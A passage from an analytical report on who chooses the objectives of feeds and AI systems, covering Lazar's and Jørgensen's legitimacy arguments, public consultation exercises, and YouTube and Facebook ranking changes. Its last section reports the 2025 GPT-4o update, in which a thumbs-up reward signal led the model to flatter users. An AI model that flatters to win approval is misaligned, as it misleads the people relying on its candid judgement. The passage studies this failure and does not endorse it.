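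Gamba and colleagues (2026) see the danger in the technical rules that agents depend on. Their example is a change Google announced in 2019 to its Chrome browser. Under the old rules, an ad blocker could inspect each request a page made and cancel the ones that fetched advertisements. Under the new rules, it had to give Chrome a limited list of instructions in advance. Google did not ban ad blockers, and it cited security and speed as reasons for the change, but Chrome could no longer run the volunteers' blocking lists in full. Developers dispute how much protection users lost, and Firefox kept the old system. Tools that re-rank feeds are often browser extensions too, so a browser company could weaken them in the same way.

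The equivalent for agents is the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting them to outside services. The AI company Anthropic released it in November 2024 and gave it to a new foundation in December 2025. Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI sit on the foundation's governing board, while organisations representing users have no formal standing. Anyone can propose a change to the standard, but an affected user has no way to challenge the outcome.

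The argument relies on an analogy with four older technologies, and Gamba and colleagues leave the outcome open. The standard is free to use, and anyone can run their own agent on it. The board powers they list also cover only budgets, investments and membership, which is some way short of deciding what an agent may do with a feed. Their point about hosting is stronger, because most agents run on a provider's computers and can reach only the services the provider permits. If the provider blocks a social network, the user can't make the agent fetch posts from it.

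Gamba and colleagues want users' representatives to have formal standing in the foundation, with a procedure for contesting rules that harm users. They also want agents to owe users a duty like the one financial advisers owe their clients. The Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the development of internet standards, provides some precedent by directing that protocol decisions favour end users where interests conflict.

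## The proposal to make the choice of objective answerable to the public

Some decisions about a feed can't be left to each user because they affect other people. A third group of critics thinks the people affected should make those decisions together, or at least be able to hold whoever makes them to account. Reich and his co-authors argue for this in *System Error* partly because of engineers' failings. The philosopher Seth Lazar, who also helped write the proposal for agents that rank a user's feed, reaches the same conclusion in *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024). He bases it on the kind of power that platforms hold, so his argument would apply even if engineers had no failings.

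### How a platform comes to govern

Lazar starts with algorithmic intermediaries, his term for computer systems that connect people and actively shape how they deal with one another. Social networks, search engines, online marketplaces and chatbots count, and so does email, because software scans and filters it. A program that helps a judge decide on bail does not count, since nobody communicates through it. The Algorithmic City of the title is the whole network of relationships that run through such systems.

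Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes. Companies that run intermediaries have power over their users in all three ways. A change in search ranking can ruin a shop. In Meta's virtual-reality world, software keeps avatars apart, so one user can't grope another even if willing to break the rules. Recommendations influence what people believe and want. Intermediaries also give users power over one another, and Lazar suspects that many or even most of the problems of digital life come from other users. Over time, these forms of power change politics, markets and friendship.

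Go-betweens have always had some of this power. Lazar's examples include Iago, who could adapt his lies to Othello but could deceive only a few people at a time. Law and language shape whole societies, but nobody can change them quickly. A large platform has both Iago's flexibility and the reach of a law. Lazar cites Mark Zuckerberg's decision to change Facebook's feed to reduce the spread of polarising posts. This combination makes the power more worrying, but it also means that an identifiable person is responsible for it and could use it differently.

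Lazar defines governing as deciding the norms of an institution or community, implementing them and, if necessary, enforcing them. Software that blocks pirated films governs because it applies a norm against piracy, whereas a targeted advertisement is only meant to sell something. A company might say that raising the weight on replies is more like the advertisement, since the company is only trying to make a product that people use more.

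Lazar's account suggests two reasons to make the choice of objective answerable to the public. A platform that hosts public discussion has to put posts in some order, so it determines who gets heard when users compete for attention. Healthy public debate is also something people can only have together, which gives them a claim to control it together. These reasons are good for political posts on a very large network but much weaker for a film service's homepage.

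He does not want to abolish this power, because people get too much from intermediaries to give them up, and a platform that refused to govern would let the strong prey on the weak.

### What the power is for, how it is used and who may use it

When a company has power over a group of users, it could interfere with them wrongly, which threatens their liberty. It also stands above them, which is hard to square with treating them as equals. And the company, rather than the users, sets the terms on which they live together. A good enough result might outweigh these objections, as in an emergency, but Lazar would rather remove them, which requires good answers to three separate questions.

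| Question | What Lazar requires | For the weight on a reply |
|---|---|---|
| What is the power for? | Ends that are worth pursuing | Does promoting conversation do people good? |
| How is it used? | Known limits, consistent rules and a way to challenge decisions | Can people see the weight and contest it? |
| Who may use it? | Someone authorised by the people subject to the power, through democratic procedures | Who gave this team the right to set it? |

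A company's power over its users raises three questions: what the power is used for, how it is used, and whether the company has any right to it. A well-meaning developer who finds an excellent objective has answered only the first. The complaint that the objective is imposed concerns the other two. Lazar makes the same criticism of AI companies that present their chatbots as aligned with human values, because those companies alone decide which values to use.

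Lazar finds that Meta's Oversight Board often makes reasonable decisions and that its procedures are impeccable. But in his view it "lacks authority to govern" because it exists by Facebook's decision.

Some philosophers think that using power wisely is enough to earn a right to it. Lazar replies that people disagree deeply about what is wise, and that anyone who appoints themselves the judge treats everyone else's judgement as worth less. This reply is strong when the disagreement is about values, but weaker when it is about whether a formula will increase harassment, since an engineer may well know more about that than the public.

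Lazar accepts that platforms have less power than states, which can take people's property, freedom and lives. He thinks demanding standards still apply, because minor decisions about single posts add up across billions of people, and because a few executives make those decisions. He calls the lecture "a tasting menu" of the questions that political philosophy needs to answer. He doesn't say which institution should authorise a ranking formula, or how often, so a company that wanted to comply would not know how.

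### Rules that people can see

Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) that the people who authorise a power must be able to find out whether its holders are using it properly. He calls this requirement publicity. Without it, nobody could hold the powerful to their limits, and authorising them would be like consenting to something without knowing what it was.

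Lazar imagines a town that decides to appoint 100 litter constables. A computer picks them at random, notifies only the people it has picked, and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up litter you did not drop. The stranger may be a constable, but nobody can prove it, so you have no more reason to obey than if a passer-by had asked. Lazar concludes that the town tried to give the constables authority and failed, because it did so in secret.

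When companies explain their decisions at all, they usually explain them to the people affected. Lazar thinks they owe explanations mainly to the whole community. A user whose post is demoted may have no grounds for complaint if the post was spam, but everyone has an interest in knowing whether the platform demotes posts for good reasons.

Law meets part of this requirement. A legislature that wants people to obey a speed limit has to tell them what it is, and people can break the law in public and invite others to join them. Lazar calls these features, publicity and resistibility, "accidental virtues" of law, and a platform can work without either. He imagines a city called Pre-Emptopolis, where software makes every forbidden act impossible, so there is no need for police or published rules. People there could reasonably ask what gave the designers the right to decide what was possible.

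Real feeds are far from Pre-Emptopolis, but the problem appears on a small scale when a feed demotes a post, because its author may simply conclude that the post was dull. Publishing the weights, as X now does, lets outsiders see that a rule exists but gives users no way to challenge it.

Lazar also rejects the reply that unhappy users can leave. Even if they had a decent alternative, somebody would first have to work out what a decently governed platform would be. The reply would also let a platform that made no effort to govern well benefit from the efforts of a rival that did, by pointing out that its users were free to move there.

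### Whether law is any different

In comments on an earlier version of the lecture, the philosopher Renée Jørgensen agrees that designing an intermediary is a form of governing. But in *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, Jørgensen (2023) objects that Lazar starts by asking what gives the ruler a right to rule. She would start by asking what the people under that power need in order to avoid oppression. Feminist philosophers such as Iris Marion Young and Susan Okin have long taken that approach to families, markets and other institutions where power does not come only from the state.

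She also thinks Lazar exaggerates the contrast with law, which can make things impossible too. Well into the 1880s, married women in the United States could not keep property in their own names. The law did not need to threaten them with punishment, because it treated a wife as part of her husband's legal person. Physical design can work in the same way, as when armrests on a park bench stop people from lying down.

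Jørgensen explains the difference by the type of option rather than by the technology. Some options exist only because an institution provides them, such as being married, winning the World Cup or calling another user on an app. Whoever runs the institution can remove them with one decision. Others are general abilities, such as speaking, which are hard to control anywhere. When the Chinese authorities suppressed criticism in 2022, protesters held up blank sheets of paper in the street, while people online got past the filters by repeating the characters for "good" and "yes".

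Her distinction is useful when applied to a feed. Posting is a general ability, and users find ways round most filters, but only the platform can recommend a user to strangers. A user who loses those recommendations has no substitute on that platform.

Lazar and Jørgensen also disagree about whether a platform can be as neutral as a state. Lazar argues that a state can set broad limits and let people live as they like within them, whereas a platform's designers have to decide which acts to make possible and which posts to promote. Jørgensen answers that a platform does not endorse every sentence it lets people post, and that a state cannot avoid taking sides either, since it must decide whom to recognise as a parent and where to put public benches.

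In the 2024 text of the lecture, Lazar partly concedes the point, noting that the law creates some options too and that the contrast is one of degree. Jørgensen's criticism makes platforms look less unusual, but no easier to justify. She ends by asking for a "right to the algorithmic city", under which users would have an appropriate influence over the rules as well as access to the service. This adds to Lazar's demand, because even a properly authorised ruler would have to respect the rights of the people subject to its rules. Lazar's research lab has announced, in *The Algorithmic City*, that the lectures are forthcoming with Oxford University Press, along with Jørgensen's comments and Lazar's reply.

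### Principles that people could fairly accept

Giving people influence over the rules won't make them agree about values. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, starts from this problem in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). He writes about AI in general, but the same problem applies to feeds. Even a developer who had found the true theory of morality could not persuade everyone of it by evidence and argument, and building it into a powerful technology would impose it on those who disagreed. Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people could accept as fair while still disagreeing about much else. He considers three ways to find them, two of which draw on the political philosopher John Rawls.

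One approach is to look for an overlapping consensus, a set of principles that people support for different reasons. Human rights are the best candidate. A religious believer may support them because life is sacred, and a secular lawyer because they restrain governments. But principles with broad support tend to be vague. Gabriel cites a survey of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, which converged on five principles, including transparency and fairness, but differed widely on what those principles meant. Companies had written the largest share of the guidelines, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America had little part in them.

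Another approach is to ask what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who they were or what they believed. This is more useful for ruling out bad objectives than for choosing between decent ones. Someone choosing a feed's objective in this position would not know whether they would enjoy online quarrels or be the target of one, so they would probably reject a formula that slightly amused millions by exposing a few people to relentless abuse. It is harder to say whether they would give local news more weight than comedy, since neither choice treats anyone very badly.

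That leaves voting, which Gabriel values because it shows that people have actually endorsed a principle, not merely that it would be reasonable for them to do so. However, voting has a problem that the Marquis de Condorcet noticed in the eighteenth century. Suppose that a platform's users fall into three equal groups, and each group ranks three possible priorities for the feed:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
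|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Friends | Local news | Entertainment |
| Group B | Local news | Entertainment | Friends |
| Group C | Entertainment | Friends | Local news |

Two-thirds prefer friends to local news, two-thirds prefer local news to entertainment, and two-thirds prefer entertainment to friends. Whichever priority wins, two-thirds would have preferred another. If the company first holds a vote between friends and local news and then puts the winner against entertainment, entertainment wins. If it starts with local news against entertainment, friends win in the end. The company could get the result it wanted by choosing the order of the votes. Preferences don't always form a circle like this, but the theorems Gabriel cites show that no method of combining rankings avoids every problem of this kind.

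Gabriel concludes that designing a fair procedure is more of an art than a calculation. He and Geoff Keeling develop the idea in *A Matter of Principle*, which argues that AI systems should follow principles that come from fair processes and that developers can justify to the people affected. They think that aiming to make a system "helpful, honest and harmless" is not enough, because it does not provide that justification.

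### Companies ask the public

Several companies have tried to bring the public into such decisions. Meta has held forums with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Participants read briefing material, talk in small groups, question experts and answer the same survey before and after. In December 2022, more than 6,000 people from 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality. In October 2023, about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed AI chatbots, and most found it acceptable for a chatbot to behave like a human as long as users knew it was a chatbot. Meta chose the topics and did not have to follow the results.

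Anthropic's 2023 experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, trained a model on rules from the public. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. Software divided the voters into two groups by how they voted, and the researchers kept rules that both groups supported, much as Community Notes does. About half of the ideas on the public's list overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution, the written principles it used in training. The model trained on the public's list showed less social bias in tests than one trained on Anthropic's, and was about as good at language and mathematics. The public's model remained a research model, but Anthropic later added a principle from the exercise, on disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

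Even if the public wrote the whole list of principles, it would control less than it seems. Lazar describes Anthropic's first constitution as a "charming hodgepodge" that drew on both the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Its principles overlapped, conflicted and were not ranked, so the model did much of the interpreting.

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked people to judge examples instead of principles. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each read between five and twenty requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each one and explained their choices. OpenAI then had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's document describing how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic material,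 and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is weaker support for the Model Spec than it seems. OpenAI notes that the ranking model had already learned from data on human preferences, which may partly explain why it agreed with people, regardless of what the Model Spec said. OpenAI also chose the requests.

Researchers and an automated system turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI reviewed these internally, adopting some, deferring others and setting others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. It did not check with the participants that the final proposals matched what they had meant. The public therefore had some effect on the product, but OpenAI did not have to follow the result, and it said it would be less likely to accept changes to its highest-level rules.

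In January 2026 the company released the criteria that participants had written and rated. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests. One request asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Under some criteria, the answer should leave out moral and religious commentary, while under others it should cover the Islamic context and the drawbacks for women.

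To score an answer against criteria like these, the researchers weighted each criterion by multiplying its average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who had rated it. If one person writes a criterion and rates it 10, its weight is 10 × 1 = 10. If sixteen people give another criterion an average of 6, its weight is 6 × 2 = 12, slightly more than the first. A plain average would favour the first criterion by 10 to 6, while adding up all the ratings would favour the second by 96 to 10. Hitzig and colleagues say that their rule is not necessarily the best, and they released the data partly so that others could try different ones.

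In a test of the scores with 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, participants preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The criteria are therefore a useful record of what this group wanted, but a rough guide to what any one person wants.

None of these exercises involved asking the public about a feed's ranking formula. Sampling people and comparing outputs would work for feeds too, but the companies tried it on chatbots and virtual reality instead.

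### What a public decision would still impose

A majority can impose an objective, as a company can. If 60% of users vote for a calmer feed, the other 40% get an objective they voted against. Democratic approval can make that imposition legitimate without removing it. In *Algorithms and the justification of power*, a report on one of Lazar's seminars, MacInnes worries that the threat to individual freedom online comes partly from "normal people", who use these systems to make others conform. OpenAI's data has a mild version of the same problem. The researchers made a shorter list of up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each request, and they warn that it often reflects the dominant views among participants.

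Requiring support from opposing groups, as Anthropic did, protects minorities better than a simple majority would. But it leaves the most disputed questions unanswered, so the company's default stands on those questions. Rights of the kind Jørgensen has in mind would help more, because no vote could override them. Users could also keep the power to change their own settings, so that the vote decided only the default and the limits needed to protect other people.

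A harder problem is that a platform's users live in many countries. Lazar concedes that a government's approval means little to users who are not its citizens, which is one reason he thinks state regulation can't fully supply the authority that platforms lack. An international sample can include too few people from each country to measure opinion there precisely. About a third of OpenAI's participants lived in the United States, which leaves an average of roughly 37 in each of the other eighteen countries. Even a random sample of 37 people has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, and OpenAI's sample left out anybody who could not read English. A platform could consult each country separately and vary its formula, at least where posts rarely cross borders.

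Critics also doubt that ordinary people know enough to choose an objective. But experiments like the Prosocial Ranking Challenge can measure what a ranker does to polarisation and to users' experience, so a panel would only have to judge how much each matters relative to the other. Engineers have no special expertise in that judgement. The panel would need to see the trade-off, however. OpenAI's participants judged each answer in isolation, so someone could approve of erotica without weighing it against children's safety.

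The most damaging objection is that consultation can make a company's decision look democratic while leaving the company in charge. OpenAI says that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone, but in the process it describes, its own reviewers made the final decisions. It admits that a process this automated "may not offer enough legitimacy". According to MINT Lab's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, the philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that neither crowdsourcing nor training on a constitution makes a model's answers politically legitimate where people reasonably disagree.

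From 2009, Facebook let its users vote on changes to its terms, and the result was binding if at least 30% of active users took part. In December 2012, about 670,000 people voted on a package that included abolishing the votes, and nearly nine in ten of them opposed it. Turnout fell short of the roughly 300 million needed, so Facebook went ahead. A randomly chosen panel would not depend on turnout, but the company would have to promise beforehand to follow the panel's decision.

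Short of that, a company can make the advice it receives harder to ignore. OpenAI released its participants' answers, so outsiders can compare them with the Model Spec and ask about the differences. The check would be stronger if a company also had to publish, by a fixed date, its reasons for rejecting each proposal, and if someone outside the company chose the questions participants answer.

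## Honest mistake or business interest: YouTube, Facebook and ChatGPT

A company that had to explain why it rejected a change would also reveal a lot about why feeds go wrong. Some critics think developers make honest mistakes about what to measure, while others think companies know the measures are bad and keep them because they are profitable. A company that made an honest mistake should adopt a better objective once it learns of one, but a company protecting its profits will do so only when the change costs it nothing, and someone else will have to insist on the other changes. Users have no say in the objective in either case, so the complaint that developers impose values on them doesn't depend on which explanation is right.

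YouTube, Facebook and OpenAI have each changed what their systems optimise for, with a stated good purpose, and the results alarmed some of their own staff. Each company then had to decide on fixes that might reduce usage or growth.

### YouTube counts minutes instead of clicks

Until 2012, YouTube's recommender system favoured videos that attracted clicks. Misleading titles and revealing pictures won clicks, but disappointed viewers left after a few seconds. That year, YouTube told video-makers it would instead suggest videos that increased the time people spent watching. It also announced the same objective for its search results. In a later account for YouTube, Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering, said views immediately fell by 20%. The company accepted the loss because it believed viewers were getting more value.

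To stop clickbait, YouTube only had to check whether people kept watching the video they had clicked on. It chose to count the videos they watched afterwards as well, so a video did well by keeping someone on the site. The company said openly that it took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier, and it told video-makers that longer viewing also meant more revenue. Users were then watching about four billion hours a month, and YouTube wrote that it had a lot of growing to do compared with television.

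YouTube set a goal of a billion hours a day, about seven and a half times that figure, and reached it in October 2016. Daily Herald's *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant*, a 2019 Bloomberg investigation, covers staff warnings about what people were watching and draws on conversations with more than twenty current and recent employees. They said colleagues who wanted to flag false or inflammatory videos, or at least track them, were in effect told not to rock the boat. Yonatan Zunger, a privacy engineer at Google, proposed that YouTube stop recommending videos that came close to breaking its rules. YouTube turned him down in or before 2016 and adopted much the same policy in January 2019. A spokeswoman denied that the company put engagement above everything else and said it had spent the previous two years working on these problems.

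By then YouTube had also changed what it measured. *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) cites a spokeswoman who said the recommender system had taken account of satisfaction since 2016. Goodrow describes a measure called valued watch time. YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time they spent on it only if they give it four or five. A model trained on the answers predicts the ratings everyone else would have given. A late night of random videos can therefore add hours of watch time but very little valued watch time, provided people admit in their ratings that they regret it.

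Measuring satisfaction also misses problems, because fans rate their favourites highly whatever anyone else thinks of them. Bergen and Shaw cite a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy, whose five latest videos had more than thirty likes for every dislike. Goodrow accepts that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube therefore uses the judgements of trained human raters to overrule its viewers on news and science. This may well be right, but it means YouTube decides when its users' satisfaction counts.

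These repairs may not have cost YouTube any money. Goodrow reports that when the company demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. He adds that many advertisers refuse to appear beside videos that come close to breaking the rules, so each view of such a video loses money. If this was already true in 2016, YouTube turned Zunger down against its own interest, which looks more like misjudgement than greed. But YouTube acted much more firmly after an advertiser boycott that began in March 2017.

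The harder test is whether YouTube would make a repair that reduces viewing. Court exhibits offer some evidence. They come from lawsuits over YouTube's design, in which the company has agreed in principle to pay US school districts about $3 billion (Reuters, *YouTube nears $3 billion settlement with US school districts over addiction claims*, 2026). In a 2019 strategy document, staff wrote that driving more frequent daily use was "not well aligned" with their efforts on digital well-being. In 2021 a product manager said that the team had looked into helping people who watch late at night, but that other projects offered a higher return on investment.

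Both extracts come from *YouTube* (2026), a selection of exhibits published with hostile commentary by the campaign group Tech Oversight Project. The group takes the remark about returns to mean that protecting children's sleep was not profitable enough. But the manager was writing in a plan for well-being work, and may have meant that other well-being projects would do more good for the same effort. Creator Handbook reports a YouTube executive's explanation that another exhibit, a 2012 email containing the words "viewer addiction", was about a separate app for making videos.

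Goodrow defended the billion-hour goal at the Los Angeles trial where Zuckerberg also testified. He told jurors that YouTube "is not designed to maximise time" but to give people the most value, according to The Star's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (2026). The plaintiff's lawyer pointed out that Goodrow's pay rose with the company's share price. YouTube did set out to increase watch time for at least about four years. Goodrow's answer makes sense only if he treats time as a measure of value, which is how YouTube justified the objective in 2012.

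### Facebook puts a price on meaningful interaction

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, copied internal documents that her lawyers later gave to US regulators and Congress. As a result, outsiders know more about Facebook's 2018 ranking change than about almost any other.

Mark Zuckerberg announced in January 2018 that Facebook's feed would favour posts that led friends and family to interact. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with other people, and he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. Hagey and Horwitz's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* describes internal documents that show another motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether. One employee gave both reasons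 in a training video, saying that the company had an ethical duty not to turn users into zombies and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

Facebook called its new measure meaningful social interactions, or MSI. It gave points to each reaction a post received, and ranked the feed to produce as many points as possible. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, lists the values for the first half of 2018:

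| Reaction to a post | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji such as "love" or "angry", or a reshare with no added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it contained about five or more different words. Facebook then multiplied the points according to how close the two people were, by 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A significant comment was worth 30 points, so one from a stranger earned 30 × 0.3 = 9. The formula scored insults the same way as condolences, so a quarrel with twenty such comments earned as much as 180 likes from friends, if a friend's like kept its full value of 1.

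Staff had just over a month to choose these numbers. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about who interacted with them than about how, which helped staff set the multipliers for closeness. Many placed little value on having their posts reshared, yet a reshare still earned 5 or 30 points.

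Facebook combined the survey with earlier experiments in which some posts had received a few extra likes and others a few extra comments. Staff used the results to estimate how much each kind of feedback encouraged people to post again. The weights therefore reflected both what people called meaningful and what would keep them supplying Facebook with posts. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society told Metz that the survey seemed to have ignored the content of the posts and comments.

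By the company's measures, the change mostly worked. The fall in comments slowed and the number of daily users held up better. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the 2019 internal note that Metz describes records an increase in time spent looking at the feed. If both are right, the company gave up less than his announcement suggested.

### What Facebook's staff found

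By the summer of 2018, Facebook's own surveys showed that many users thought their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to the company that divisive posts were spreading while his staff's work on self-care and animals struggled. A researcher then looked at BuzzFeed and thirteen other publishers and found that links with more negative comments got more clicks. The researcher warned that Facebook could not go on "feeding users fast-food" for long.

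Political parties adapted too. In April 2019 Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party had gone from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, and that its social media team blamed the new ranking. Spanish parties said they felt trapped in negative campaigning. Both the parties and BuzzFeed had a motive to blame the algorithm, since the parties could avoid responsibility for attacking their opponents and BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic. Still, their complaints are consistent with one another and with what the formula rewarded.

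Data from outside the company fit the pattern but do not prove the cause. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change* (2019) reports that engagement with news on Facebook was 50% higher in early 2019 than in 2018, and that "angry" was the most common reaction emoji on political stories. It adds that the same stories might have risen without help from the ranking.

Facebook argued that no ranking change is "the source of the world's divisions". In *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, a spokesperson told FOX Business that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed, and that meaningful contact with friends and family was better for people than the alternative. Both statements can be true even if the narrower charge is also true, that the formula made political posts nastier than they would otherwise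 have been.

### Repairs that cost use, and repairs that didn't

Staff proposed several fixes, the most important of which concerned what they called downstream MSI. When Facebook scored a post, it counted the reactions it expected both from the user and from people further along a chain of reshares. This favoured posts that would spread far among strangers, and Facebook's researchers had found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. In early tests, reducing the downstream points for civic and health posts reduced false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

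Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other subjects. She wrote afterwards that he was open to testing it, but that "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". This is ambiguous evidence that he put growth above safety, though critics often quote it as proof. MSI was also the company's official measure of whether Facebook was doing people good, so someone who still believed in it could have refused for the users' sake. But by April 2020, his researchers had been telling the company for well over a year that the measure was failing. A Facebook plan for countries at risk of violence did propose removing the downstream points from all posts, though staff intended to judge the results partly by MSI and by how often people opened the app.

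An experiment later in 2020 is better evidence because it did not involve a measure with two meanings. Facebook had asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, and posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated bad. Engineers trained a model to predict these answers and moved posts it predicted users would rate bad lower in the feed. The model worked, but people opened Facebook less often. The team wrote that this drop "motivated us to try a different approach" (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020, *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*). Facebook then approved a version that demoted a larger set of posts less strongly, which left more objectionable material in the feed but did not reduce use. A spokesman replied that the company never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent. That still allows the effect to be decisive when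 other considerations are evenly balanced.

The "angry" emoji is weaker evidence for the business explanation than its fame suggests. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that Facebook cut the emoji's weight from 5 in 2017 to 4 in 2018, 1.5 in 2020 and zero in September of that year. Staff suspected from the start that the extra points would promote controversial posts. In 2019 data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation and toxic posts, and from July that year colleagues proposed cutting the weight. When Facebook cut it to zero, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity did not change.

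So Facebook avoided the fix for more than a year, perhaps because it feared a loss that never came, but the documents also contain other reasons. Some employees pointed out that anger can be essential to protests against corrupt governments, and the magazine Reason makes a similar point about videos of police abuse. One employee wrote that the more cautious side had won because managers did not want to treat one emotion differently from another. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that the original weight applied to all five new emojis, and describes the result as an unintended consequence rather than a plan to profit from anger.

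The numbers support Techdirt to some extent. Each week in 2020, people clicked "angry" 429 million times and "like" 63 billion times. Even at five points each, angry reactions would have earned only about 3% as many points as likes. Comments worth 30 points each probably did far more than angry reactions to reward quarrels.

Fear of politicians also stopped some fixes. Roose and colleagues report that policy executives vetoed a plan to notify users who had interacted with false news, because most of the notices would have gone to people sharing stories from right-wing sites. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of this work, disputed this account, saying the tool had not worked well enough. If Roose and colleagues are right, the executives acted out of political fear rather than because of a measurement mistake or a wish for more engagement.

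### ChatGPT learns from the thumbs-up

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people used in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them absurdly, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and the company had meant to make the chatbot's default personality "more intuitive and effective". By 28 April it was withdrawing the update.

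OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. During this stage of training, the model writes several answers to a request, reward signals rate each one, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. One signal might rate correctness and another safety. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

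OpenAI has not published the weights, but invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT to assess their weak business plan.

| Answer | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Rating if thumbs count for 20% | Rating if thumbs count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

When the thumbs ratings count for 20%, the candid answer scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74, which is higher than the flattering answer's score. The flattering answer scores higher once the ratings count for more than a third. A developer can therefore end up rewarding flattery without anyone deciding that it is good, just as Facebook could end up promoting quarrels without anyone there deciding to.

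OpenAI's automated tests before the release looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. In an A/B test, the small group who tried the update liked it. That test was unlikely to catch the problem because, much like the new reward signal, it measured whether people were pleased with an answer at the time. Only the expert testers, who talk to each model before release, noticed that something felt "slightly off". OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised that such doubts could block future releases even when the figures looked good.

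Later reporting makes the episode look less innocent. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, published in the New York Times, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than forty current and former employees. Four said that people who tried the update, known internally as HH, were also more likely to come back every day. The rate of return had become an important measure for the product team. OpenAI had written that no hands-on tester explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees recalled that the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss it. Anthropic, a competitor, had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

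The flattery continued after OpenAI withdrew HH. The company went back to a version from late March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too flattering. It did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding, so the trade-off was between safety and capability rather than safety and engagement. In August it released GPT-5, which flattered less and challenged delusions more readily, but some users found it cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with people, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI also began letting customers choose a friendlier personality.

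OpenAI eventually retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, despite protests from users attached to it. By then only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users chose it on a given day, according to Fortune (2026), so retiring it put little growth at risk.

### Testing the two explanations

Haugen told the British Parliament in 2021 that anger and hate were the easiest way to grow on Facebook, and that the company would not give up even small amounts of profit for safety. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), the social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff argues more generally that companies such as Google and Facebook turn records of people's behaviour into predictions and sell these to advertisers. Behaviour is easiest to predict when someone is steering it, she argues, so the companies have a reason to steer it. On her account, the business requires engagement-based ranking, and better intentions would change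 little.

ChatGPT is a difficult case for that argument because it carried no advertising in April 2025. It earned money from subscriptions, and most of its users paid nothing. If flattery can come from a product without advertising, then advertising isn't necessary for this kind of failure. A broader business explanation could still hold, in which any company that needs to impress investors and beat competitors will favour whatever brings people back. Andrew Bosworth's 2016 memo on growth fits this explanation better than it fits Zuboff's.

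The evidence for an honest mistake is strongest for each company's initial choice of objective. Clicks were a bad measure, and watch time was a reasonable attempt at a better one. James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, said the company had hoped to bring people closer together but had grown too complex to understand how the change might backfire. OpenAI's flattering update embarrassed the company within days, which no sensible plan for profit would have included. All three companies had chosen a measure that could represent both the users' good and the company's, so developers could raise it with a clear conscience.

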